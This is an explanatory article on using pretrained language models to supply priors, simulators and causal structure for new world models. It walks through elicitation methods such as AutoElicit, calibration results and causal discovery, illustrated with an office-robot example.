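# Using pretrained language models to start new structured world models

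## What does it mean to start a world model from a language model's knowledge?

A world model predicts how the state of some domain changes over time, including in response to actions. A program can learn one from data alone, by recording what follows what, but a new domain often has too little data for that. Researchers therefore take part of the model from a pretrained language model, which is a neural network already trained to predict text, and learn the rest from the data. The training text describes kitchens, diseases, house prices and falling objects at length, and a network that predicts such text well contains a good deal of information about how these things usually behave, which is all that "knowledge" needs to mean here.

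Suppose a robot has to fetch a toaster in an office building it has never visited. It has no record of which room holds the toaster, which doors need a badge or how much longer the lift takes at lunchtime, and its owner wants the job done in minutes rather than after a week of exploration. A language model contains a lot of information about buildings in general, though nothing about this one. The difficulty is getting that information into the robot's model in a form that the robot's own observations can correct.

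### World models and structured models

Researchers disagree about how much the term "world model" covers. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey, write it as a probability distribution:

p(next state, next observation, reward | current state, action)

The bar means "given", and the reward is a score for how well the agent is doing. Under the survey's definition, a world model differs from other predictors in that it takes the action as an input, can run forward for many steps, and supports some decision. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. A learned floor plan would meet Zhu's definition, but it wouldn't meet the survey's unless it also included what happens when the robot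 moves. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reserves the term for models of the physical world. It traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions on them before acting.

The survey's narrower definition suits the robot, which has to choose what to do, though it leaves out models without actions. Many experiments with language models' numbers use such models, often regressions that predict an outcome from measured features. These experiments are relevant because a regression can be one component of a world model, but success in a regression doesn't show that a robot could use the whole model successfully in a building.

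A structured model, such as a causal graph, a set of equations or a program, has parts with stated meanings that a person can read and edit individually. *One Life to Learn* (2025) contrasts world models written as executable code, which people can interpret and edit, with the latent models that agents more often learn, whose dynamics are stored in a neural network's weights. A neural network has no line that states a single rule. If the robot's model does have a line stating that the east door opens only with a badge, the building's manager can delete it when the lock is removed.

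### Four things a language model can supply

The simplest thing a language model can contribute to a world model is a number. In *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026) built a household robot system that asks a language model a multiple-choice question about where a toaster is, with kitchen, bathroom, living room and garage as the lettered options. The system takes the score the model gives each letter and rescales the scores to sum to one, which gives the robot its starting probabilities. Statisticians can get prior distributions for a regression's coefficients in much the same way. In the procedure from *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025), they describe the problem and the model they intend to fit, then ask the language model for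 a centre and a spread for each coefficient.

The quality of the numbers depends on what one asks for. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (Miura, 2026) asks for positions within a room instead of a choice between rooms. Miura built maps of likely object positions from room layouts that two language models generated. A search guided by these maps covered less floor than a search with no prior information, but the reduction was less than a third of that from a map built from real rooms. After Miura smoothed both maps, it was less than two thirds.

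A language model can also supply a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. For example, presenting a badge opens the door, and a fire alarm stops the lift. Given the names of the variables, the language model proposes arrows, and data are then used to test them or set their strengths. These arrows carry more information than a list of things that go together. The robot in *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (2026) uses a language model's associations between objects and furniture, for instance that cups tend to stand near food and drinks. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a formal model of acting when the true state is hidden.) These associations help the robot decide where to look, but they don't show that moving the cups would leave the food where it is.

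A language model can also draft a program, called a code world model, that takes a state and an action and returns what comes next. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models turn written descriptions of nine simple games into formal models. Of 135 drafts, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, but only 28 of those matched the researchers' reference. The comparison tolerates renamed states but can penalise a draft that divides the states more finely or coarsely than the reference does, so some of the 106 mismatches may be reasonable alternatives. Even so, the fact that a program runs is weak evidence that it describes the right game.

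Finally, a builder can take the language model's own weights as the initial parameters of a new network and continue training on data from the domain. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) did this with two fairly small language models. After training on 40,000 recorded episodes from ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, both predicted the next state exactly in more than 99% of cases. Measuring how much the pretrained weights contributed requires a comparison with the same training started from random weights. The result is a structured model only if the builder places the network inside a larger model with named parts.

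### Using the language model itself as the simulator

One can skip all of this and use the language model itself as the world model. The user describes the lobby, the robot and the intended action in a prompt, and takes the continuation as the prediction. Li and colleagues also tested this approach. In ALFWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state exactly in 65% of cases with no examples in the prompt and in 77% with three. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 59% without examples and 57% with them. These results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

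The main difference, which higher accuracy would not remove, is that simulation by prompt gives the builder no separate model. The prediction about the east door depends on billions of weights, and nobody can find and correct the part responsible. The robot's observations enter only as added text in the prompt (in-context learning), and no explicit rule determines how much they count relative to what the network learned in training.

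On this last point, Kim and colleagues compared two versions of a robot system that searches a home for an object. In one, GPT-4o revised the robot's beliefs after every look around a room. In the other, a standard probability calculation revised them, using language models mainly to measure which objects resemble each other. Both versions started without information about where the object was. The version with the probability calculation finished sooner on average in all six household layouts, each tested with fifty simulated homes. In homes with six rooms and twelve surfaces, the average difference was roughly twelve minutes, though times varied widely from home to home.

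### Combining the prior with the data

The explicit calculation is Bayes' rule. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. In symbols:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Here θ is the hypothesis, D is the data, and dividing by p(D) makes the probabilities sum to one. The hypothesis may be a number, a graph or a program. Statisticians call p(θ) the prior and p(θ | D) the posterior. They call turning a human expert's knowledge into a prior "prior elicitation". A language model takes the place of the expert in that process.

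In the toaster example, an invented prior gives the office kitchen 70% and each of three other rooms 10%. The robot views 80% of the kitchen and detects no toaster. Kim and colleagues allow a 1% chance of missing an object in plain view and a 1% chance of a false sighting. If the toaster is in the kitchen, the robot detects no toaster with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. If it is elsewhere, that probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.992. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability and rescaling lowers the kitchen's probability to about 33% and raises each other room's to about 22%. The kitchen is still the best guess, because a fifth of it remains unseen.

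For quantities on a continuous scale, a common choice is a normal prior, the bell curve, with mean m and spread t (its standard deviation). Let a single observation have noise s, also a standard deviation, and let n observations have the average ȳ. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior mean = (k × m + n × ȳ) / (k + n), where k = s²/t²

and a posterior spread of s/√(k + n). The prior behaves exactly like k = s²/t² extra observations whose average is m. Medical statisticians use the same idea when they plan trials. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* describes a prior's "effective sample size" as, in simple cases, the number of observations the prior is worth. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* works this out for a prior on the effect of the drug upadacitinib. With a spread of 1.70, and assuming a noise of 8, the prior is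 worth about 22 patients.

An invented example shows what the robot could gain. Suppose that a lift journey takes 2 minutes longer at lunchtime than usual, that individual journeys vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and that the robot has made four of them. A language model's estimate is 1.5 extra minutes, with a standard deviation of 1 minute. This prior carries as much weight as 4²/1² = 16 journeys, so the combined estimate is four fifths prior and one fifth data. Over many repetitions, the combined estimate averages 1.6 minutes, which is 0.4 too low, and varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 minutes because the robot sees a different four journeys each time. Its root-mean-square error is therefore √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57 minutes.

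| Starting point | Worth in journeys | Average shortfall | Scatter | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's prior: mean 1.5, spread 1 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Vague prior: mean 0, spread 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| The four journeys alone | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give the general formula. With d for the distance between the prior mean and the truth,

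mean squared error = (s⁴d² + ns²t⁴) / (s² + nt²)²

Without a prior, the robot would need 50 journeys to reduce its typical error to 0.57. The prior saves so many journeys because, in this example, its mean is only half a minute from the truth. If the mean were a bad guess, the sixteen imaginary journeys would pull the estimate towards it just as strongly.

### Where the idea came from

Statisticians had been eliciting priors from human experts for decades before anyone tried a language model. In *LMPriors*, Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022) observed that most learning algorithms ignore the names of their variables. An algorithm given commute times and favourite colours may find a relationship that any person reading the labels would dismiss. They gave GPT-3 variable names and short descriptions and turned its output into a prior. One experiment tested whether this helped identify which of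 two variables causes the other. They added the logarithm of the ratio between GPT-3's probabilities for the two directions to the score of an algorithm that used only the data, which is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. The algorithm alone was right in 58.7% of cases, GPT-3 alone in 83.5% and the two together in 84.5%. Nearly all of the gain over the algorithm alone thus came from the labels, but the pairs came from a dataset already public in 2016, so GPT-3 may have seen some of them in training. In another experiment, they told GPT-3 that a navigating robot was not waterproof and used its judgements to adjust the robot's rewards. The robot entered water about 2,900 times during training, against about 8,300 without the adjustment. Choi and colleagues also warned that biases in the language model's training data could pass into whatever it helps to build.

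### Three senses of "unfamiliar"

The office building is unfamiliar to the robot, but "unfamiliar" could mean different things, and what a language model can contribute depends heavily on which meaning applies.

The building may be new only to the learner. The robot has never been inside, but the language model's training text has many descriptions of offices with kitchens and kitchens with toasters. This is the most favourable case for the approach. Kim and colleagues' main simulations are of this kind, because they sampled their homes from a dataset whose objects are where people would expect them.

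The domain may also be absent from the training text, as with a building that uses a newly invented transport system. This is hard to arrange in an experiment. Zou and Liu used New York housing data from 2026, later than the language model's training text, but the model could still draw on the general tendency of larger homes to cost more. When they also hid the names of the features, Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same uninformative prior every time, with mean 0 and spread 1 for every coefficient. A language model can still find structure without names if it is given data. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model received only sequences of actions and resulting observations from seven small environments, without names or descriptions, and recovered structure in all of them. It inferred that structure from the data in the prompt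 rather than from prior knowledge of the domain.

The domain may also contradict the text the language model was trained on, as in a building where the toaster is in the bathroom or a green light means stop. The model then supplies plenty of information, but it is wrong. Zou and Liu deliberately created this situation by attaching the wrong descriptions to features. Kim and colleagues came close to it by placing objects at random, which removes the usual regularities without reversing them. Across five such homes, the versions that updated by Bayes' rule always completed the task, whereas the version that left the updating to the language model failed in three. Five homes is a small sample, but the result is in the expected direction, since Bayes' rule lowers a wrong prior by a calculable amount after each empty room, while a prompted language model may not lower it at all.

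## How are numerical priors drawn from a language model?

The most direct method is to ask the language model for the numbers, but a program must then convert its text reply into a probability distribution before Bayes' rule can combine it with data. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) sets out a complete procedure for this and tests it on medical data. It uses linear models, which multiply each measured feature by a coefficient and add up the results. Clinicians are used to reading such models, but labelled cases are often scarce, so a good prior on each coefficient could save a lot of work.

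### From a description to a distribution

AutoElicit starts with a two-part prompt written by a person. The first part gives the language model a role, such as an expert on urinary infections. The second lists the features and asks for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. A language model rewords each part ten times, and pairing every role with every request produces 100 prompts. The program sends each one to the language model separately because the answer can change with the wording.

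Every answer contains one normal distribution per coefficient. For a given coefficient θ, AutoElicit combines the 100 distributions into a mixture:

p(θ) = Σₖ πₖ N(θ | μₖ, σₖ²), with k running from 1 to 100

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation in the kth answer, and N is the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The weights πₖ come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares that sum to one, set so that every version counts equally on average.

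For the office lift, an invented prompt might read: "You are an engineer who studies lifts in office buildings. I am fitting a linear model of journey time in minutes, with three features: floors travelled, people waiting, and whether the day is a Friday. I have rescaled each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Give a normal prior for each coefficient, as JSON." (JSON is a text format that programs can read.) The answer might be:

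`{"floors": {"mean": 0.6, "sd": 0.2}, "waiting": {"mean": 0.5, "sd": 0.2}, "friday": {"mean": 0.3, "sd": 0.1}}`

The table shows what would result from using three equally weighted versions of the question instead of 100. The number after each ± is a standard deviation.

| Coefficient | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floors travelled | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.60 ± 0.20 |
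| People waiting | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.4 ± 0.3 | 0.50 ± 0.25 |
| Friday | 0.3 ± 0.1 | −0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.10 ± 0.30 |

The variance of a mixture is the average of the stated variances plus the variance of the means, so disagreement between answers widens the prior. For Fridays, each answer has a narrow spread but the means differ in sign, so the mixture has two humps. Capstick and colleagues found a two-humped prior in GPT-3.5-turbo's answers about the texture of breast tumours.

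Bayes' rule then reweights each hump by how well it predicted the data. Suppose the Friday effect estimated from the robot's own journeys is −0.2 minutes, with a standard error of 0.2. The negative hump's share rises from a third to about 85%, and the combined estimate is −0.21. A single normal prior with the same overall mean and spread would have given −0.11.

This calculation treats one coefficient by itself. In a real fit, the coefficients depend on one another and the posterior has no short formula, so Capstick and colleagues used a sampling algorithm to draw 25,000 sets of coefficients from it.

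### What the priors added when examples were few

The main experiments used the early-2024 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, and a compressed 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 from 2025. All three are now several generations old. The experiments compared each model's priors with a prior that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every coefficient, which the researchers call uninformative.

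One test used artificial data from the equation y = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ with a little noise. After five examples, the error on new data was about a tenth as large with priors from the language models as with the uninformative prior. After 20 examples, the errors were equal. However, the prompt stated the equation, so the test measured whether a language model can turn a full description into a distribution, not whether it has knowledge of any domain.

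Capstick and colleagues also tried telling GPT-3.5-turbo only that the relationship was linear. The model returned average means of 0.5, −0.32 and 0.56 for coefficients whose true values were 2, −1 and 1. The average standard deviations were 0.12, 0.08 and 0.14, which puts the first true value more than twelve standard deviations from its prior mean. These priors did worse than the uninformative one. Also telling the model the effect of the first feature cut the error by a factor of about a hundred.

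The four public datasets concerned heart disease, diabetes, underactive thyroids and breast cancer. On each, at least one language model's prior beat the uninformative prior at every training size, but the model that did so varied by dataset. For heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its prior made no difference. The DeepSeek model gave the best thyroid prior by a wide margin, but its diabetes prior was worse than the uninformative one. GPT-4-turbo's thyroid prior helped at small training sizes but was too narrow for the data to change it much. With more examples, GPT-3.5-turbo's thyroid prior did better. Two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, did worse than the uninformative prior on heart disease. A user who picks the best language model after seeing the test results will therefore overestimate how well a single model chosen in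 advance would perform.

The most useful test used private data, which no language model could have memorised. The data came from a study of people living with dementia, in which infrared sensors around the home and a mat in the bed recorded activity, sleep and physiology. The task was to detect urinary tract infections. A health professional had to analyse a urine sample for each label, and the dataset had 371 labelled days from 78 people. Of those days, 101 were positive. The researchers put each person's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. Priors from all three language models gave higher accuracy than the uninformative prior at every training size.

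With about 15 labels, a model with an elicited prior reached an accuracy that a model with an uninformative prior reached only with the number of labels available 220 days later. The claim that AutoElicit saves over six months of labelling comes from this comparison. The researchers measured the saving in labels, but the saving in time is a projection. The study had added devices along the way, including the one that recorded sleep, and the researchers calculated accuracy on data from a later period. They then matched the number of labels to the date on which the study had collected that many, which assumes that all the devices had been in place from the start.

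A human expert can also add knowledge to the prompt in plain language. Capstick and colleagues told the model that previous infections, waking at night and frequent bathroom use all make an infection more likely. The priors for those three coefficients moved upwards, but accuracy improved only slightly because GPT-3.5-turbo's priors already tended in that direction. The whole process costs about 7 cents per dataset with GPT-3.5-turbo and $1.26 with GPT-4-turbo.

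### Does the language model use the same prior when it predicts?

The alternative to AutoElicit is in-context learning, where the labelled cases go in the prompt. To compare the two, Capstick and colleagues worked out the prior that in-context learning implied by treating the language model as a black box that behaves like a linear model.

Researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo to predict with a linear model and gave it 25 random sets of feature values but no labelled cases. They then fitted a linear model to its predictions. The fitted coefficients are the ones the language model was in effect using, and they count as one draw from its implicit prior. Repeating this five times for each of 100 task descriptions gave 500 draws. Repeating the procedure with 25 real labelled cases added to the prompt gave draws from the implicit posterior.

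The implicit prior didn't match the elicited one. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), the gap ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary infections. Most implicit coefficients were close to zero, even for features where GPT-3.5-turbo gave clearly positive or negative priors when asked. Either the elicited numbers misrepresent what the network contains, or the network doesn't use that information when it predicts. Capstick and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. The infection results give this some support, because the elicited numbers improved predictions on data the network had not been trained on.

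They also checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo updated correctly. They used Bayes' rule to update its implicit prior on the same 25 cases, then compared the result with its implicit posterior. The two agreed for diabetes but visibly differed for heart disease. The check was uninformative for thyroid disease and breast cancer because GPT-3.5-turbo stopped behaving like a linear model once it had examples in the prompt. They conclude that the model is only inconsistently Bayesian. This conclusion rests on one old model and two usable datasets, and the gaps were just 0.02 and 0.04 on the same scale from 0 to 1. The mismatch between the two priors is much larger and provides better evidence against relying on in-context predictions.

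To choose between the methods for a given dataset, Capstick and colleagues propose the Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = p(D | elicited prior) / p(D | in-context learning)

Each term is the probability that a method assigns to the observed data D before learning from them, averaged over the parameter values plausible under that method. If an elicited prior gave the robot's recorded journeys a probability of 0.02 and in-context learning gave them 0.005, the factor would be 4 in favour of the elicited prior. A prior scores badly if it is wrong or so wide that it spreads probability over outcomes that never occur.

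In their experiments, Capstick and colleagues estimated the logarithm of the factor from average log-likelihoods on 25 data points. This isn't quite the same quantity, since averaging logarithms penalises a few very bad draws more heavily. By this measure, the elicited priors beat the uninformative prior on every dataset, but in-context learning did not. Which did better between elicited priors and in-context learning depended on the task. The researchers still recommend elicitation, partly because the comparison makes sense only where in-context learning is roughly Bayesian, and partly because a prior takes fewer resources to use and is easier to inspect. Users with spare labelled data can also use the same calculation to choose between priors from different language models.

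### Sampling a prior through repeated predictions

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used a method from psychology experiments on people to estimate a model's prior from repeated predictions, without asking it for a distribution. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they told it a man's current age and asked it to predict his age at death. They then drew a new current age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again in a fresh prompt, and repeated this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. The final predictions from all the chains form the estimate of the prior.

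The method works if the language model answers by sampling from its posterior. If the lifespan h follows the prior p(h), and the experimenter draws the current age d from p(d | h), then a new h drawn from the posterior p(h | d) also follows p(h). The prior is thus the only distribution that the procedure leaves unchanged, and under mild conditions a chain of repeated draws converges to it from any starting point.

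Some of the quantities they studied are ones that a causal world model needs. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to judge how strongly a protein affects whether a gene is active, when background causes can also activate the gene. If the background activates it with probability w₀ and the protein would do so by itself with probability w₁, then

p(active | protein present) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

The chains settled on distributions that looked like those from human participants, within seven rounds for proteins that activate the gene and eight for proteins that suppress it. Zhu and Griffiths then used the recovered priors to predict fresh judgements by GPT-4. These priors described GPT-4's behaviour a little better than a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. Their predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.86 for activating proteins and 0.79 for suppressing proteins, against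 0.85 and 0.72 for the flat prior. In the suppressing case, however, the recovered prior had a slightly larger average error. The experiment didn't test whether the recovered priors would help to model real genes.

A coin-flipping experiment shows why the difference matters. GPT-4 estimated from ten flips how often a coin would land heads, and that estimate was used to generate the next ten flips. Repeating this produced chains that drifted to a U-shaped distribution, with most coins landing almost always heads or almost always tails. Chains run with people do the same, but this prior is unsuitable for an ordinary coin. A predictor that only repeated the last observed proportion would also drift to the extremes, because a chain that reached ten heads out of ten would stay there. GPT-4's results for everyday quantities were more sensible. Its prior for how long pharaohs reigned was more realistic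 than that of people, who tend to overestimate.

The method's key assumption, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge, is that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. Capstick and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, though they tested a weaker model on regressions with several features, which is harder than predicting one familiar quantity.

### Priors on hidden states

All the priors so far describe parameters, which stay fixed while the model runs. LaMPP, which Li, Chen, Sharma and Andreas introduced in 2023, instead uses a language model to assign prior probabilities to different states of the scene in front of a robot or camera. It combines these priors with evidence from a vision system in a graphical model, a diagram whose connections represent probabilistic dependences between variables.

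Say the robot's camera sees a metal box on a counter. The image would be slightly more probable if the box were a printer (0.6) than if it were a toaster (0.4). Given that the room is a kitchen, a language model puts toasters at 0.9 and printers at 0.1. Multiplying and rescaling gives

p(toaster) = 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

The same image could lead to the opposite conclusion in another room. In Capstick and colleagues' summary, LaMPP improved predictions in vision tasks for inputs that were rare, new in structure or unlike the training data. One would expect a prior to help with such inputs, since a vision system has seen few of them. Kim and colleagues' household robot, with its multiple-choice question about the toaster, uses language-model probabilities in a similar way.

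### Do the priors have the right width?

A prior with the wrong width can be as harmful as one with the wrong centre. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* tested for both errors in priors from Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model. Each chatbot had to propose two sets of priors, one "moderately informative" and one "weakly informative", justify them and state its confidence in each set. The two tasks were to model heart disease from six measurements, such as age and cholesterol, and to model the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age.

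The moderately informative priors pointed the right way for every variable. They put heart disease at a higher rate in men, for example, and made concrete weaker with more water. Their widths were much less reliable. The researchers compared each prior with the range of values that the data supported, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when a prior gives little probability to values that the data favour. It also penalises a prior for being needlessly wide. Lower is better:

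| Chatbot | Heart, moderate | Heart, weak | Concrete, moderate | Concrete, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

For heart disease, many of the moderate priors were too narrow, and Claude's and Gemini's weak priors did better. ChatGPT's weak priors were so wide that they contributed almost nothing. All three chatbots reported more confidence in their moderate set (60% or 65%), although it was worse for two of them. Some of the disagreement may come from the data, since 46% of the people in the heart dataset had the disease, far more than in the general population. For concrete, Claude's and Gemini's moderate priors were the best, while ChatGPT's were far too narrow.

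None of the priors improved predictions significantly in either task. The researchers had expected this, because both datasets were large enough for the data to outweigh the prior. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether such priors help when data are scarce.

Larger tests with direct questions show the same overconfidence. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several language models for 99% intervals on estimation questions, and on average the intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% intervals on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. These intervals contained the true answer between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5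 reaching about 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under 10%. Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage.

These questions concerned population statistics, and the results for coefficients may differ. Suppose the figures do carry over and a language model's errors follow a normal curve. If its 95% intervals contain the truth only 44% of the time, its typical error is about 3.4 times the standard deviation it states. The number of observations a prior counts for depends on the square of that standard deviation, so Bayes' rule would give the prior about 11 times too much weight. The lift prior that supposedly counted for 16 journeys should then count for fewer than two.

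The intervals can still contain useful information about relative uncertainty. Hobor and colleagues corrected them with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much to widen the other intervals. They divided each error by the width of the stated interval, found the value that 95% of these ratios stayed below, and used it to scale the other intervals. Coverage then came close to 95% in most cases. The corrected intervals were typically four to ten times as wide as the originals. Hobor and colleagues describe the widening as two to five times, but their formula extends the interval by two to five original widths on each side of the estimate. The method also needs at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, which someone starting on a new domain may not have.

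The centres of a language model's priors have some value even when the widths are poor. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models for distributions over 178 statistics that are unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of adults with a particular combination of illnesses and blood values. They judged the priors to be about as useful as five samples from the population. On the health questions, OpenAI's o4-mini, used alone, beat an estimate from a sample of five people 74% of the time and an estimate from a sample of 30 people 38% of the time. For statistics about jobs, the figures were 37% and 9%.

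Renda and colleagues then combined o4-mini's priors with samples and compared the results with those from a nearly flat prior and the same samples. The results using o4-mini's priors were closer to the truth in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the subject and sample size. However, a nearly flat prior is a weak baseline. Across all the models, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

### Stronger comparisons

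The choice of baseline also affects how to interpret AutoElicit's results. Without a language model, a statistician can improve on a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 by keeping the mean at 0 and estimating the standard deviation from the data, a method called empirical Bayes. Zou and Liu included such priors in their 2026 tests. On the diabetes data, which Capstick and colleagues had also used, Claude Opus 4.7's prior gave an error of 0.846 with 20 training examples. This was 13% lower than the 0.972 from the prior with standard deviation 1, but less than 1% lower than the 0.852 from empirical Bayes. Most of the apparent gain on this dataset came from using a sensible standard deviation, which doesn't require any knowledge of diabetes.

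The gain was clearer on the New York housing data. With 20 examples, a prior from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reduced the error by 5.8% compared with the best alternative, but by 100 examples the advantage had disappeared. On an older set of Californian house prices, an empirical Bayes prior had a clearly lower average error than Claude's prior, but this was due to a few extreme cases, and Claude's prior did better on the rest.

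Zou and Liu also tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 18 more regression problems, selected by a rule they had fixed in advance. With 20 examples, its priors lowered the error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems compared with the strongest conventional prior, made little difference on eight, and raised the error by 8.8% to 57% on four. Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions were unrelated to how their numbers were generated, so a careful user might have avoided them. Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model, and nobody has run the same 18 problems with a frontier model.

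Much of the error arises because the language models, when asked for a feature's coefficient, tend to return its overall association with the outcome, whereas a regression needs its effect with the other features held fixed. In the lift example, suppose that lunchtime itself adds nothing to a journey, that each standard deviation of people waiting adds 0.5 minutes, and that the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Lunchtime, considered alone, then appears to add 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 minutes. A prior with means of 0.5 and 0.4 counts the crowd twice, and it predicts an extra 0.9 minutes instead of 0.5 when both features are one standard deviation above average. On the Californian data, this kind of error accounted for 97% of the squared distance between the prior means and the true coefficients. Neither rewording the prompt nor correcting the numbers afterwards with the known correlations fixed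 it.

The language model's figures for the overall associations are still useful. Estimating the associations from 20 examples instead gave results that were 7% to 13% worse.

Because the errors have a common cause, asking the model again doesn't remove them. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors from different wordings of a prompt, and similar correlations between repeated answers and between models from different companies. The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer. This casts doubt on the value of AutoElicit's 100 rewordings, and Capstick and colleagues themselves saw little change in accuracy when they used fewer. AutoElicit's mixture does no harm, because 100 identical answers produce a prior exactly as wide as one answer does. Some other methods multiply the distributions together as if each were independent evidence, so 100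 identical answers make the prior ten times narrower and give it 100 times the weight.

Because the stated widths are unreliable, Zou and Liu take only the centre from the language model and choose the width that makes the observed data most probable. If the data lie far from the centre, the width grows and the prior loses influence. On the three benchmarks where the language model's centre was good, this method was 0.5% to 2.5% less accurate than using the stated widths. In a test with randomly chosen true coefficients, where any centre would be wrong, it cut the harm to about a quarter. On an air-quality dataset, it reduced the increase in error from 17.5% to 4.3%. Mixing in a vague prior gave further protection.

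## Can a language model supply the causal structure?

A prior on a coefficient is useful only once someone has decided which variables belong in the equation. In a causal model, the graph determines this by showing which variables directly affect which others. An algorithm can learn much of a graph from data, but some arrows stay undecided however much data it has. A language model may be able to help decide them.

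### Why data can leave an arrow undecided

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, explain the problem with two variables. As an invented example, take a log of 100 hours in the office building. The fire alarm rang in 10 of them, and the lift stopped in 9 of those 10. The lift also stopped in 9 of the 90 hours without an alarm. If the alarm stops the lift, the probability of both in the same hour is

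P(alarm) × P(stopped | alarm) = 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

If a stopped lift sets off the alarm, it is

P(stopped) × P(alarm | stopped) = 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.09

The other combinations also match, since these are two ways of writing the same joint probability. We could not distinguish the two graphs, even with a log of a million hours.

The two graphs make different predictions when someone acts on the system, so a robot that uses the model to choose actions needs the right one. For example, if a technician switches the lift off, the chance of an alarm stays at 10% under the first graph but rises to 50% under the second.

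A third variable sometimes makes it possible to determine the direction. Suppose power cuts also stop the lift and happen independently of alarms. Among the hours when the lift is out, the two are related, because a power cut is more likely if no alarm rang. An algorithm can use this pattern to orient both arrows into the stopped lift, which is called a collider because two arrows point into it. A chain, such as alarm → stopped lift → crowd in the lobby, doesn't produce this pattern. The reversed chain implies the same independences, and so does a graph in which the stopped lift causes both the alarm and the crowd. Graphs that share the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Some algorithms choose between them by making assumptions about the noise, but the choice may be wrong if those assumptions are false.

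### Four uses for a language model's answers

A builder can treat the language model's arrows as fixed constraints. Srivastava and colleagues do this with the PC algorithm, a standard method that starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the pair is independent, possibly with other variables held fixed, and then orients the remaining links where it can. Their version gives the language model's links their proposed directions before orienting the rest, and keeps those links even if a test finds the pair independent, so a wrong arrow stays in the graph.

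A soft prior gives each arrow a probability instead. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) uses priors of finite strength so that data can still remove an arrow, and *PRCD-MAP* (2026) learns how much weight to give the prior. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses constraints, but keeps only those on which the model's repeated answers agree and lets evidence from the data override them.

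The language model can also supply just an ordering of the variables. If the alarm comes before the lift, no arrow may run from the lift to the alarm, but there need not be an arrow between them. Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery*, describe earlier work that builds an ordering from questions about three variables at a time. An ordering avoids the common mistake of taking an indirect cause for a direct one, since the alarm precedes the crowd whether or not its effect runs through the lift.

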